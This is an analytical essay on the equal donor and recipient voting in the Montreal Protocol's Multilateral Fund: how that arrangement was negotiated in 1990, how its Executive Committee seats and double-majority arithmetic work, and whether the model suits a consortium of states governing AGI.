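# Equal voting power for donor and recipient states in the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, and whether it suits an AGI consortium

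## The ozone treaty, its two groups of states and its fund

The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol pays developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. It has operated since 1991. The Executive Committee, a board of fourteen states, runs it. Seven come from the group of countries that pay in and seven from the group that may draw money out, and a proposal that goes to a vote fails unless a majority of each group supports it. Governments do not often share control of their money this way. At the World Bank, for example, a country's votes depend mostly on its shareholding.

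The Fund's equal voting arrangement may be relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Under some proposals, a consortium of states would build or control AGI together and offer other states a share of the benefits if they limited their own AI development. Those states would presumably want some say over the promised benefits, and the Fund is a rare case in which recipients got as much say as donors. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on how the ozone treaty works and which states belong to it.

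### The chemicals and the limits of 1987

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam, are stable enough to reach that height intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone.

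Industry's first substitutes for CFCs included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These also contain chlorine, but most of the molecules break down in the lower atmosphere, so a tonne of HCFCs does much less harm to ozone than a tonne of CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and the treaty helped to spread them. In 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because users needed replacements for CFCs and HCFCs, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that services the treaty. That October the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the treaty to HFCs, the first chemicals it covered that do not deplete ozone.

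The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, limits production and consumption rather than emissions, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can count these amounts at factories and ports, without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. The Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 2* first required each party to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze. Production limits followed the same steps, with an extra allowance of 10 to 15 per cent, partly so that factories in rich countries could keep supplying poor ones.

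Later meetings went much further. The table gives the current end points, leaving out small exemptions for uses that have no good substitute.

| Chemicals | Harm | End point for donor states | End point for recipient states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Severe ozone loss, strong warming | Zero by 1996 | Zero by 2010 |
| HCFCs | Milder ozone loss, strong warming | Zero by 2020 | Zero by 2030 |
| HFCs | Strong warming only | 85 per cent cut by 2036 | 80 per cent cut by 2045, or 85 per cent by 2047 |

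### Article 5 status and the grace period

The two right-hand columns of the table differ because of Article 5 of the treaty. A developing country qualified under it if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Under the Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 5*, such a state could meet each limit ten years late but could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime.

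Under that ceiling, a country of 100 million people could consume up to 30,000 tonnes a year (weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone), and many poor countries started far below their ceiling. When the delay ended, a developing country had to cut from its average for 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower, whereas rich countries had to cut from their 1986 levels. So a developing country could join in 1989, increase its use of CFCs for several years, and still comply fully.

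Recipient states' deadline for phasing out CFCs ended up fourteen years after donor states' deadline, instead of the planned ten. The schedule that the parties adopted in London in 1990 required donor states to finish by 2000, which gave recipient states until 2010. Donor states later moved their own deadline to 1996.

The test depends on consumption and development status on dates now long past. The Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 5* sets 1 January 1999 as the last date for being under the consumption threshold, so the group's membership is dated. The Ozone Secretariat's *Classification of Parties* lists 147 Article 5 parties, including China, India, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The 51 others include the European Union, which is a party in its own right, and Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, neither of which is rich. "Recipient state" is therefore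 shorthand for an Article 5 party, and "donor state" for any other party. The shorthand is fairly good, though Korea, Singapore and the Emirates do not ask the Fund for money, as the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, points out in a briefing for the Executive Committee (EIA 2026). They still count as members of the recipients' group, and the Emirates reported the second-highest HFC consumption in that group for 2024, after China.

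The parties dropped the flat ten-year delay for the newer chemicals and wrote separate schedules. Recipient states had to freeze HCFCs in 2013 at their average for 2009 and 2010. They then had to cut them to 90 per cent of that average in 2015, 65 per cent in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mostly for servicing old equipment. Most recipient states had to freeze HFCs in 2024, and a second group, which includes India, must do so in 2028.

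These HFC freezes can allow use to grow. The baseline for a recipient state on the first track is its average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of its old HCFC baseline, because some HCFC users are expected to switch to HFCs. EIA calculated that 69 of the 84 national HFC plans the Fund had approved set targets for 2029 above the country's actual use in 2020 to 2022, so those countries can consume more than before and still comply with the phase-down.

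### One grant, from budget to factory

In the 1987 treaty, parties undertook to "facilitate" aid and credits for developing countries, but they set no sum, fund or deadline. They made a firm promise in 1990, after hard bargaining, by rewriting Article 10. It now provides for a fund that must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of recipient states. These are the extra costs of complying with the treaty, as defined by rules that both groups accept. The Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 10* also requires this money to be additional to other aid.

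A small grant to Ecuador shows how the treaty, its two groups of states and its fund work together. The Ecuadorian manufacturer Induglob had a production line for household and commercial refrigerators that used HFC-134a. The line could switch to propane and isobutane, which barely warm the climate.

The Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all the treaty's members, sets the Fund's budget every three years after considering an estimate of needs from an expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. It set the budget for 2021 to 2023 at US$540 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's list of past budgets. Donor states share the cost using the United Nations scale of assessments, the formula that divides the UN's own budget among its members, roughly by national income.

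The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* require the committee to write the criteria for which projects qualify and to approve projects. They require its approval only for proposals above US$500,000, but it must also hear complaints from recipient states about smaller ones. In practice, the committee also rules on smaller proposals, including the Ecuadorian one.

The Fund Secretariat reviews each proposal before it reaches the Committee. It is a small office in Montreal that works for the Committee and is separate from the Ozone Secretariat. Its review can change a proposal. Nigeria's latest HFC plan originally included a study of whether the country could make its own hydrocarbon refrigerants. The Fund Secretariat noted that the rules cover refrigerant production only under a separate budget heading, and that Nigeria had never produced HFCs or HCFCs. The study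 was then dropped from the plan. EIA objected that this reading supports only countries that once made the harmful chemicals. That seems a fair complaint about the rule, but the Fund Secretariat was applying rules that the Committee had written.

In December 2022 the Committee approved the Ecuadorian project. The Multilateral Fund's *Decision 91/59* (2022) granted US$267,885 for the conversion and another US$18,752, or 7 per cent, to the agency that would manage it. The line had used 10.42 tonnes of HFC-134a, which warm the climate as much as 14,901 tonnes of carbon dioxide. As a condition of approval, the Committee would deduct that amount from the starting point for Ecuador's future HFC reductions. The starting point tracks the consumption that the Fund may still pay to remove, so the deduction prevents Ecuador from asking for money to remove the same tonnes again.

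The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the Fund's treasurer, pays the agency that carries out the work, so the cash went to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and not to the Ecuadorian treasury. UNEP, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank carry out projects elsewhere, and in July 2026 the Committee brought in the World Meteorological Organization for three pilot projects on monitoring the atmosphere. A donor state can also run a project itself and count the cost towards up to 20 per cent of the contribution it owes.

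The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*, the Fund's terms of reference, includes two safeguards that protect the two sides. Nobody can spend the Fund's money in a country without the consent of that country's government. The Fund may not commit money before it has received the contributions, so an approved project does not depend on a donor's unpaid pledge.

Induglob's grant is a tiny part of the fund's total spending. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that between 1991 and 2025 donor states pledged US$5.14 billion, the Committee approved US$4.49 billion and agencies received US$3.90 billion. By June 2026 the Committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86 per cent of them were complete. Countries that consumed little of the controlled chemicals received about US$350 million, and larger consumers received more than ten times as much.

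At its meeting in mid-2026 the Committee approved 149 projects and activities worth US$111.3 million, as the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was US$965 million, the largest ever, but in November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for the next three years. Only US$360 million of that is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the rest is unspent money from earlier periods.

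### Members of the treaty

Recipient states are parties to the treaty, not outsiders whom rich countries pay to behave well, and this distinction matters for any comparison with AI.

Recipient states are parties to the Protocol. They sit in the Meeting of the Parties and vote there. They have legal limits of their own, with dates and percentages, and those limits apply whether or not a particular factory ever gets a grant. When the parties tighten the schedule for a chemical already in the treaty, the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. (A whole new family of chemicals is different. That takes an amendment, which each state must ratify for itself, and 23 of the 198 parties had not ratified the one on HFCs by October 2026.)

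The parties also have to report their production and trade every year. According to a 2026 document from the Ozone Secretariat, every party had reported for all years up to 2023, and 197 had reported for 2024. Only Armenia, a recipient state, had not.

The parties also follow up when individual recipient states exceed their limits. EIA's briefing lists five that reported HFC consumption above their freeze level. Mali was the furthest over, at more than four times its permitted level. The parties expect it either to ask for a correction of its baseline or to submit a plan for returning to compliance. Zambia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had recently been through the same procedure and returned to compliance.

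Both groups' duties are binding, with one large qualification. Article 5 makes the recipients' ability to meet their obligations depend on receiving the donors' money and technology. A recipient state that cannot comply because the help fell short may notify the Ozone Secretariat, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. The two groups' duties are therefore linked, since donors owe money to fellow members that have accepted limits, and recipients can cite Article 5 if the money does not come.

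In the simplest version of an AGI consortium, at least, a non-member would be in a weaker position than the ozone treaty's recipients. It would promise restraint and receive benefits, but it would not belong to the body that controls the technology, and it might have no assembly in which to vote and no treaty article to cite. The Fund's equal votes divide control among states that had joined the same agreement, whereas equal votes for non-members would give half the control over a consortium's benefits to states that had not joined it. That difference could be a reason to reject equal votes, or a reason why non-members need them more than the ozone treaty's recipients did.

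*The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 article, describes the recipients' equal voting power as "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". The Fund has lasted, and the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. But a fund run by its donors might have achieved that too, since it would have had the same factories to convert and many of the same substitutes to offer. What did equal votes change, and would they work elsewhere, particularly where the states receiving the benefits are outside the group that provides them?

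## How recipient states won equal seats

Recipient states won equal votes late in the ozone negotiations. Under the 1987 treaty, the countries that used the most CFCs had the most power over new limits.

The Meeting of the Parties could tighten the limits on CFCs and halons through an "adjustment", which binds every party after six months. The parties had to try for consensus first. If that failed, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. If 50 of 60 parties voted for a faster phase-out but the other ten used 55 per cent of the chemicals, the proposal would fail. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives the old wording in brackets beside the text that replaced it.

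The requirement to halve CFC use by 1998 was harder to cancel. Doing so took two-thirds of the votes, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of consumption, according to the 1987 text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. In March 1990 the negotiators' legal drafting group advised that replacing this cut with a faster schedule would need the same majority, according to UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*.

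Developing countries had little weight under these rules. In June 1990 the treaty's 60 parties accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). India and China were not parties, and all non-parties together accounted for less than a tenth. If India and China had joined, they would have had two votes and a small share of the consumption.

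### What replaced the consumption test

The March 1990 draft contained two alternatives. One kept the consumption test but also required the support of two-thirds of the recipient states voting. The other deleted the test, so that two-thirds of all parties would be enough. In London that June, the parties chose a different rule from either. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), an adjustment that goes to a vote needs two-thirds of all votes, a majority of the recipient states voting and a majority of the donor states voting. The parties adopted the same rule for their decisions about the new fund.

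The new rule was partly a concession by donors, since a few big consumers could no longer stop an adjustment that most rich countries wanted. But it also protected donors. More than 20 of the 54 parties at the London meeting were developing countries, so by voting together they could already block a two-thirds majority, and dozens more were likely to join the Protocol. Recipient states now make up 74 per cent of the parties, enough to win any vote that needs only two-thirds.

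The consumption test would not have protected donors for long either. In the ten years between the donor states' CFC deadline and the recipient states' deadline, recipients would have accounted for nearly all consumption, and with enough new members they would also have had two-thirds of the votes. They could then have imposed adjustments on donors without any donor's support. It is unclear whether donors' negotiators had worked this out in 1990, but it gave them a good reason to want decisions to require a separate majority of donors.

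### Why India and China stayed out

Money was a large part of developing countries' objections to the treaty. Kelly's World Bank evaluation, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), attributes the London changes to their dissatisfaction with a treaty that had no mechanism for helping them comply. Roberts, in *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, likewise writes that developing countries hesitated to ratify because of the resources compliance would take and its effects on their development.

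Developing countries also disliked the treaty's limits. At the London meeting, one developing country's representative complained that the national CFC quota meant turning away investors, and objected that the treaty held developing countries to a level 70 per cent below that of developed ones. India's representative said the original text had discriminated against developing countries.

In early 1990, negotiators in Geneva discussed an estimate of what joining the treaty might cost India. The same session considered Schmidt (1990), *International Financial and Other Mechanisms for Assistance to Developing Countries*, on which institutions could handle the aid. According to the session's report, which is filed with that study in UNEP's archive, consultants estimated that a stronger treaty would cost the Indian economy US$1.2 billion up to 2010, in 1990 dollars. If India could keep using CFCs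 to refill existing equipment, the figure fell to US$120 million, but India would face costs of about US$140 million a year after 2010. The working group noted that the consultants had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that substitutes would use more energy, and had left out possible savings from recycling.

India and China could bargain because of the CFCs they might use later. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the London meeting that two newly industrialising nations outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people. He said there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on incentives for such countries to skip CFCs.

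A third of the world's people in 1990 was about 1.8 billion. If each had used 0.3 kilograms a year, the most the treaty allowed in a developing country, the total would have been about 530,000 tonnes, roughly half of world CFC use in the mid-1980s. Negotiators that March discussed a consumption estimate of only 200,000 tonnes for all developing countries, and one delegation thought it too high. The 530,000 tonnes is not a forecast, since India and China were far below that level. But outside the treaty they would have had no ceiling, and their growth could have cancelled much of what donor states were giving up.

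The parties needed India and China mainly because of the ozone-depleting substances the two countries were expected to consume in the future, but the 1987 voting rule gave no weight to future consumption. States outside an AGI consortium would have similar bargaining power only if they could plausibly build dangerous systems themselves or delay those building them.

### Rival plans for the money

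Negotiations over aid began in Nairobi in August 1989 (UNEP, *Final Report*, 1989). By March 1990 there were two main plans. The United Kingdom had proposed one. China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, had proposed the other jointly with Finland and the Netherlands, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

| Issue | China, Group of 77, Finland and Netherlands | United Kingdom | London agreement |
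|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The parties, through a committee with balanced membership | The parties set policy and the World Bank administers the money | The parties, through a committee with seven seats for each group |
| Who pays | Donor states, in proportion to their 1986 consumption | All parties, in proportion to their UN dues | Donor states, in proportion to their UN dues |
| Costs covered | "All the incremental costs" | "Agreed incremental costs" | "All agreed incremental costs" |

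The phrase in the bottom right-hand corner is a compromise between recipient states, which got the word "all", and donors, which got "agreed". It left the parties to argue later about which costs counted. Donors' contributions were based on their UN dues, which avoided any suggestion that they were compensating for damage. Contributions based on past CFC use would have looked like compensation, and other countries could have cited them in later disputes. Several developed countries in London did, however, speak of their responsibility as polluters.

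The biggest dispute came in May 1990, when one delegation argued that the money should come from the World Bank's existing resources, with donors adding only voluntary gifts. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) does not name the country, but it is generally taken to have been the United States. Every other delegate who spoke on the point supported additional money, and the developing countries expressed their "deep dismay". The World Bank's representative said that the Bank could take responsibility for the programme only if the funding was additional.

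The sums were small for such a dispute. UNEP's *The proposed tripartite functions In the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives an estimate of US$240 million to US$260 million for the first three years. That included US$120 million of capital spending for existing parties and US$100 million to US$120 million for India, China, Brazil and others. A later American estimate was US$150 million to US$200 million in total. The donors who resisted probably worried less about this bill than about the bill for climate change, where countries might demand the same treatment.

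The donors' conditions in London fit that reading. A major potential contributor, very likely the United States again, accepted the programme provided that it created no new bureaucracy, the World Bank financed the investments and nobody treated it as a precedent. To meet the last condition, the parties added a clause under which the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues. They also described the amount of money needed as "predictable" and the problem as "scientifically established" in the preamble, so donors could later argue that climate change met neither description.

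Donors got about half of what they wanted on the World Bank's role. Schmidt had recommended a joint venture of UNEP, UNDP and the Bank under a programme approved by the parties, and the London agreement was close to that. The Bank signed an agreement with the Fund in July 1991, according to Kelly, and began to carry out investment projects. But it worked for the Executive Committee, where the voting weights of the Bank's shareholders did not apply.

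Recipient states also made concessions. Ten days before the London agreement, Tolba circulated a draft, UNEP's *Some Language for consideration by the Parties* (1990), that would have made recipients' duty to meet the limits "subject to" money and technology. Under the weaker final wording, only their ability to comply depends on this help, and the parties judge each case. One developing country had wanted technology free of charge but got a promise that donors would take "every practicable step" towards transfers on "fair and most favourable conditions". This is hard to enforce when private companies own most of the patents.

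Tolba's draft also included a committee with balanced membership, but no rule for how the committee or the parties would vote on the fund. The double-majority rule for the money therefore seems to have entered the text in the last ten days, at least three months after negotiators began discussing a separate vote for recipient states on the chemical limits. Donors had accepted something similar before. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency created in 1977, divided its voting power among rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries, and UNEP's staff had described it to the negotiators as a possible model. But rich countries and oil exporters both paid into that fund, so contributors made up two of the three groups, whereas recipient states held half the seats on the ozone fund's committee.

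### The trade ban

The parties relied on trade restrictions as well as money. Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it, and the parties tightened these restrictions in London while they were agreeing on the fund.

From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from any non-party. The 1987 text also barred developing countries that had joined from exporting these chemicals to non-parties from 1993, and the London Amendment extended that ban to every party. The parties were to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and any party that did not formally object to the list would then stop importing those products from non-parties. By 1994 they were to decide whether they could also ban imports from non-parties of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which might include electronics cleaned with CFC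 solvents.

A country could avoid the ban without joining the treaty if it showed that it fully complied with the treaty's limits. The exemption does not mention the ten-year delay for developing countries, so on that wording a poor country outside the treaty would have had to meet the rich countries' deadlines without any money from the Fund. If it joined, it would get both the delay and the money.

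Under the ban, a small country that imported all its CFCs faced losing most of its supply in 1993. India and China made their own, so losing CFC imports would probably have hurt them less than losing foreign customers for their refrigerators and air conditioners. Ratifying only the 1987 treaty would not have protected a country for long, because Article 4 now treated it as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted.

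The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from that of the money. India and China had known about the planned trade restrictions since 1987 and still stayed out until the parties offered a fund, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough. But the most damaging restrictions had not yet begun. Both countries were deciding in 1990 and 1991, when the money had just become available and the export ban was two or three years away.

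### From the interim fund to the permanent one

The London Amendment could not enter into force before 1992, and then only if 20 parties had ratified it. The parties did not want to wait, so they created an interim fund by a simple decision. It began work on 1 January 1991 with money for three years.

UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund* already contain the seven seats each for donor and recipient states, the yearly rotation of the chair between the two groups and the double-majority rule. Donor states chose Canada, Finland, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and the United States as their members. Recipient states chose Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela. Finland was chair for the first year and Mexico was vice-chair. India and China could not serve because they had not joined the Protocol.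 Nothing guaranteed a fair division of seats within each group. Trinidad and Tobago, which was a party, said that small islands and low-lying countries were especially at risk and hoped that decision-making bodies would explicitly represent them in future.

The temporary status worried at least one country that the parties were trying to attract. Its representative said in London that the country would seriously consider joining, but pointed out that the fund would cover only 1991 to 1993 and that agreement on technology was not assured. The United Kingdom, a donor, offered at least US$9 million, rising to US$15 million if other major consumers joined.

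That link between membership and money soon drew in more developing countries. Thirteen joined in the year after London, bringing the total to 71 parties, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. In June 1991 China announced that it would join, and the parties raised the interim fund to US$200 million, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1991). India followed in 1992. The London Amendment entered into force that August, and in November the parties met in Copenhagen and made the fund permanent, with the same seats and voting rule.

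### Were equal votes the price of joining?

There is good evidence that the Fund helped bring India and China into the Protocol, but it is mostly about money, and nothing in it required equal votes. It therefore does not show that the two countries joined because donors gave in to a demand for equal power. According to *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, access to the Fund was a major impetus for China's ratification. The doubtful non-party in London asked about the fund's duration and about technology. Negotiators estimated what India and China would need, and the parties increased the budget when China joined.

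There is also evidence that developing countries wanted control. China and the Group of 77 asked for balanced membership of the committee in March 1990. In May they insisted on grants from a fund "under the control of the Parties", and in London several developing countries said they wanted an executive committee directly under the parties' authority. These demands were serious and directed mainly against the World Bank, where rich countries have most of the votes. But control by the parties is not the same as a veto for recipient states, and "balanced" membership could have meant several things.

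When the London meeting adopted the amendment, India's representative said that it met many of developing countries' concerns and promised to recommend it to the Indian government. China's representative spoke of useful progress and made a similar promise. UNEP's report of their remarks contains nothing about votes. India may have counted the old consumption test among the provisions that discriminated against developing countries, but its representative did not name the test in those remarks.

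India and China probably joined for the money and because staying out threatened their trade. The argument that either would have stayed out without equal votes is weak. They might well have accepted a committee with six recipients and eight donors, or one that decided by a two-thirds majority alone, if the grants had been large enough and the World Bank had not been in charge.

Equal votes may still have made the offer of money more believable. Donors had promised to meet all "agreed" incremental costs before most of the details were settled. If donors had controlled the committee, they could have technically kept that promise while agreeing to cover very little. With half the seats and a veto, recipient states could stop donors from writing the rules alone, though donors could also stop recipients from doing so.

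## The fourteen seats, the double-majority rule and decisions by consensus

Recipient states can veto the Fund's decisions as a group, but no single state in either group has a veto. A country's influence therefore depends on which countries hold its group's seven seats on the Executive Committee and how many of them would vote with it. It also depends on the Committee's habit of deciding by consensus, since the Committee has probably never voted.

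### Who sits on the Committee

Each group chooses its own seven members for one calendar year, and the Meeting of the Parties endorses the choice. Donors therefore cannot fill the recipients' seats with the governments they find easiest to deal with. The Committee's current terms of reference, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, reserve two recipient seats for Africa, two for Asia and the Pacific, and two for Latin America and the Caribbean. The seventh rotates among those regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The donors' seats are not divided by region.

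The terms of reference that the parties adopted in 1997 did not divide the recipients' seats by region either. The parties took up the matter in 2004, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on Executive Committee* lists the result as a decision on the "need to ensure equitable geographical representation". The first members the recipients chose, for 1991, already fitted the 2004 formula, with two from Africa, two from Asia and three from Latin America. The formula probably helped Eastern Europe and Central Asia most, because it gave them a claim to a turn on the committee.

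The table sorts recent recipient members by region. The 2024 names come from *Decision XXXV/23* (2023) in ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. The later names come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/19* and *Decision XXXVII/19*.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ghana, Tunisia | Lesotho, Togo | Cameroon, Lesotho |
| Asia and the Pacific | India, Jordan, Kuwait | Bahrain, China | India, Kuwait |
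| Latin America and the Caribbean | Argentina, Cuba | Argentina, Cuba | Brazil, Cuba, Mexico |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | None | Kyrgyzstan | None |

Fifteen countries filled these 21 places. Cuba sat every year, and Argentina, India, Kuwait and Lesotho sat twice. The other 132 recipient states had no seat during the three years. They included every Pacific island state and every Caribbean country except Cuba, although Trinidad and Tobago had asked in 1990 for small islands to have explicit representation.

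If the seats rotated evenly within each group, a recipient state would serve one year in 21 and a donor state about one year in seven. Because both groups have the same number of seats, the average donor state is therefore roughly three times as likely to hold one as the average recipient.

For 2026 the donor group chose Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States. Its members on the Committee in 2025 were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States. No rule gives any country a permanent seat, but Japan and the United States sat in both years and on the first Committee in 1991.

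Central Asia is split between the two groups. Kazakhstan sat with the donors in 2026, and Kyrgyzstan sat with the recipients in 2025. This split complicated a dispute over another committee in 2026.

More than fourteen governments take part, since each member can co-opt other countries from its region. Those countries can help shape the member's position, but the seat still has one vote.

The chair alternates between the groups every year, and the other group supplies the vice-chair. In 2025 Alessandro Giuliano Peru of Italy was chair and Mathatela Ntsatsi of Lesotho was vice-chair. Ntsatsi became chair in 2026, with Paul Taylor of Australia as vice-chair.

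Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee*, which date from the interim fund, the Fund Secretariat prepares each provisional agenda in agreement with the chair and the vice-chair. It must also report on the cost of any substantive item, and members normally have that report for at least 24 hours before they discuss the item, so neither group can easily surprise the other with an expensive proposal. Because the Committee avoids votes, this control over the agenda may matter nearly as much as the voting rule.

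### Counting the votes

The Committee must decide by consensus "whenever possible", adopting a decision if no member objects. If members have exhausted all efforts at consensus, a proposal needs "a two-thirds majority of the Parties present and voting", including a majority of the recipient members and a majority of the donor members. Neither the terms of reference nor the rules of procedure contain a test for when those efforts have been exhausted.

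Two-thirds of fourteen is 9.33, so when everyone votes a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. The table shows some possible splits, and swapping the two groups doesn't change the results.

| Donors in favour | Recipients in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 9 | Fails, short of two-thirds |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, no majority of recipients |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
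| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, short of two-thirds |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Fails, short of two-thirds |

Any five members can block a proposal, because the remaining nine votes are too few to pass it. Four can block it if they are all donors or all recipients. No recipient region can do this alone, since none ever has more than three seats. No such limit applies to the donors, and in 2025 European Union members held four of the donors' seven seats, enough to block any decision by themselves. In 2026 they held three.

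The requirement for a majority in each group excludes few of the coalitions that meet the two-thirds threshold. Fourteen members can form 1,471 different coalitions of the ten or more members needed for two-thirds (1,001 of ten, 364 of eleven, 91 of twelve, 14 of thirteen and one of all fourteen). The only ones that lack a majority in one group have all seven members of the other group and exactly three from that one. There are 35 ways to choose the three, and they can come from either group, so the requirement excludes 70 coalitions, or just under 5 per cent.

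This count wrongly treats every coalition as equally likely. In a fund where donors pay and recipients spend, a proposal could very plausibly unite all the donors and split the recipients. Even then, the clause only raises the number of recipients the donors must win over from three to four.

The clause would matter much more if the groups had unequal numbers of seats. In the next table, the Committee still has fourteen seats, and every donor supports the proposal.

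| Donor seats | Recipient seats | Recipient votes needed for two-thirds | Recipient votes needed with the group clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

On a committee of ten donors and four recipients, the group clause would be the recipients' only protection. With seven seats each, the two-thirds threshold already protects them, so most of their protection comes from equal seats, and the clause raises the number of recipient votes needed by one. But recipients could also have had a veto without equal seats. In the bottom row, any two of the four recipients could stop a proposal, although fewer recipient governments would be present when members drafted it.

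The same clause has a very different effect in the Meeting of the Parties, where it applies to decisions about the Fund and to adjustments of the chemical limits. At most 197 votes can be cast there, because the European Union cannot vote in addition to its member states. The 147 recipient states could supply the 132 votes needed for two-thirds on their own, but they also need 26 of the donors' 50 votes.

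If every state votes there, the requirement for a majority of recipients has no effect. A proposal backed by all 50 donors and 73 recipients, one short of a majority of recipients, would get only 123 votes and fail the two-thirds test anyway. The requirement for a majority of donors does have an effect, because any 25 donor states can use it to block a decision. The 27 member states of the European Union, all in the donors' group, could do so on their own.

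### Abstentions and absences

Abstentions make a proposal easier to pass. In UN practice, "present and voting" normally covers only members who vote yes or no, so each abstention reduces the total from which the two-thirds majority is calculated. A proposal needs eight votes if twelve members vote, and seven if ten vote.

Suppose all seven donors and two recipients support a proposal. If the other five recipients vote against it, it has nine votes out of fourteen and fails. If four of those five abstain and one votes against, it has nine votes out of ten, including two of the three recipient votes, and passes. In the extreme case, six recipients abstain and the seventh's yes vote is enough for a majority of its group. A group that wants to use its veto therefore has to vote no, because members who abstain out of politeness could let the proposal pass.

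The wording may leave unclear how abstentions count within each group. The phrase "present and voting" appears once for the overall two-thirds and again at the end of the clause on the two groups, after the mention of the donors. It most naturally applies to both groups. If it applied only to donors, abstentions would lower the donors' threshold while the recipients' stayed at four. Nobody seems to have had to settle the point.

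The Ozone Secretariat's text of the Committee's rules sets no quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. Where the Committee has no rule, it follows the rules for the Meeting of the Parties, adapted to a body of fourteen. Members who walked out might leave the Committee without a quorum, but members who abstained would not, because they are still present.

A group could not easily use a temporary advantage to change the system. Amending the Committee's rules requires the same double majority, and the Meeting of the Parties must then endorse the amendment. The Meeting itself controls the terms of reference, which fix the seats and the voting rule.

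### A record without votes

By 2005, after fourteen years and more than 5,000 approved projects and activities, the Committee had never voted, though this evidence is now more than twenty years old. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* describes decisions as reached by a two-thirds majority with separate majorities in each group, "ensuring that neither donors nor recipients dominate". This describes the rule fairly, but it makes voting sound like the usual procedure rather than the fallback.

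In July 2026, Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, warned delegates in Bangkok that the parties might have to vote on an election the next day. She said this would be the first time in the Protocol's 40-year history that the parties could not find consensus, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The Working Group is where the parties prepare decisions for their yearly meeting.

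Seki was speaking about all the parties rather than the Committee's fourteen members. The remark is therefore strong evidence that the Meeting of the Parties had never voted, but weaker evidence that the Committee had not voted after 2005. The Committee's record of deciding by consensus probably still holds, because a contested vote would have been a well-known break with custom, and Seki could hardly have described the Protocol's history that way if one had taken place.

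### How the parties nearly voted in July 2026

The contested election was for the Implementation Committee, a separate body of ten parties that examines possible non-compliance and recommends how to respond. Five members were due to join it in January 2026, one from each of the UN's regional groups. When the parties met in Nairobi in November 2025, the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate. The parties then postponed the election of all five members and authorised an extraordinary meeting. The disagreement within one group therefore delayed the other four groups' candidates by more than half a year.

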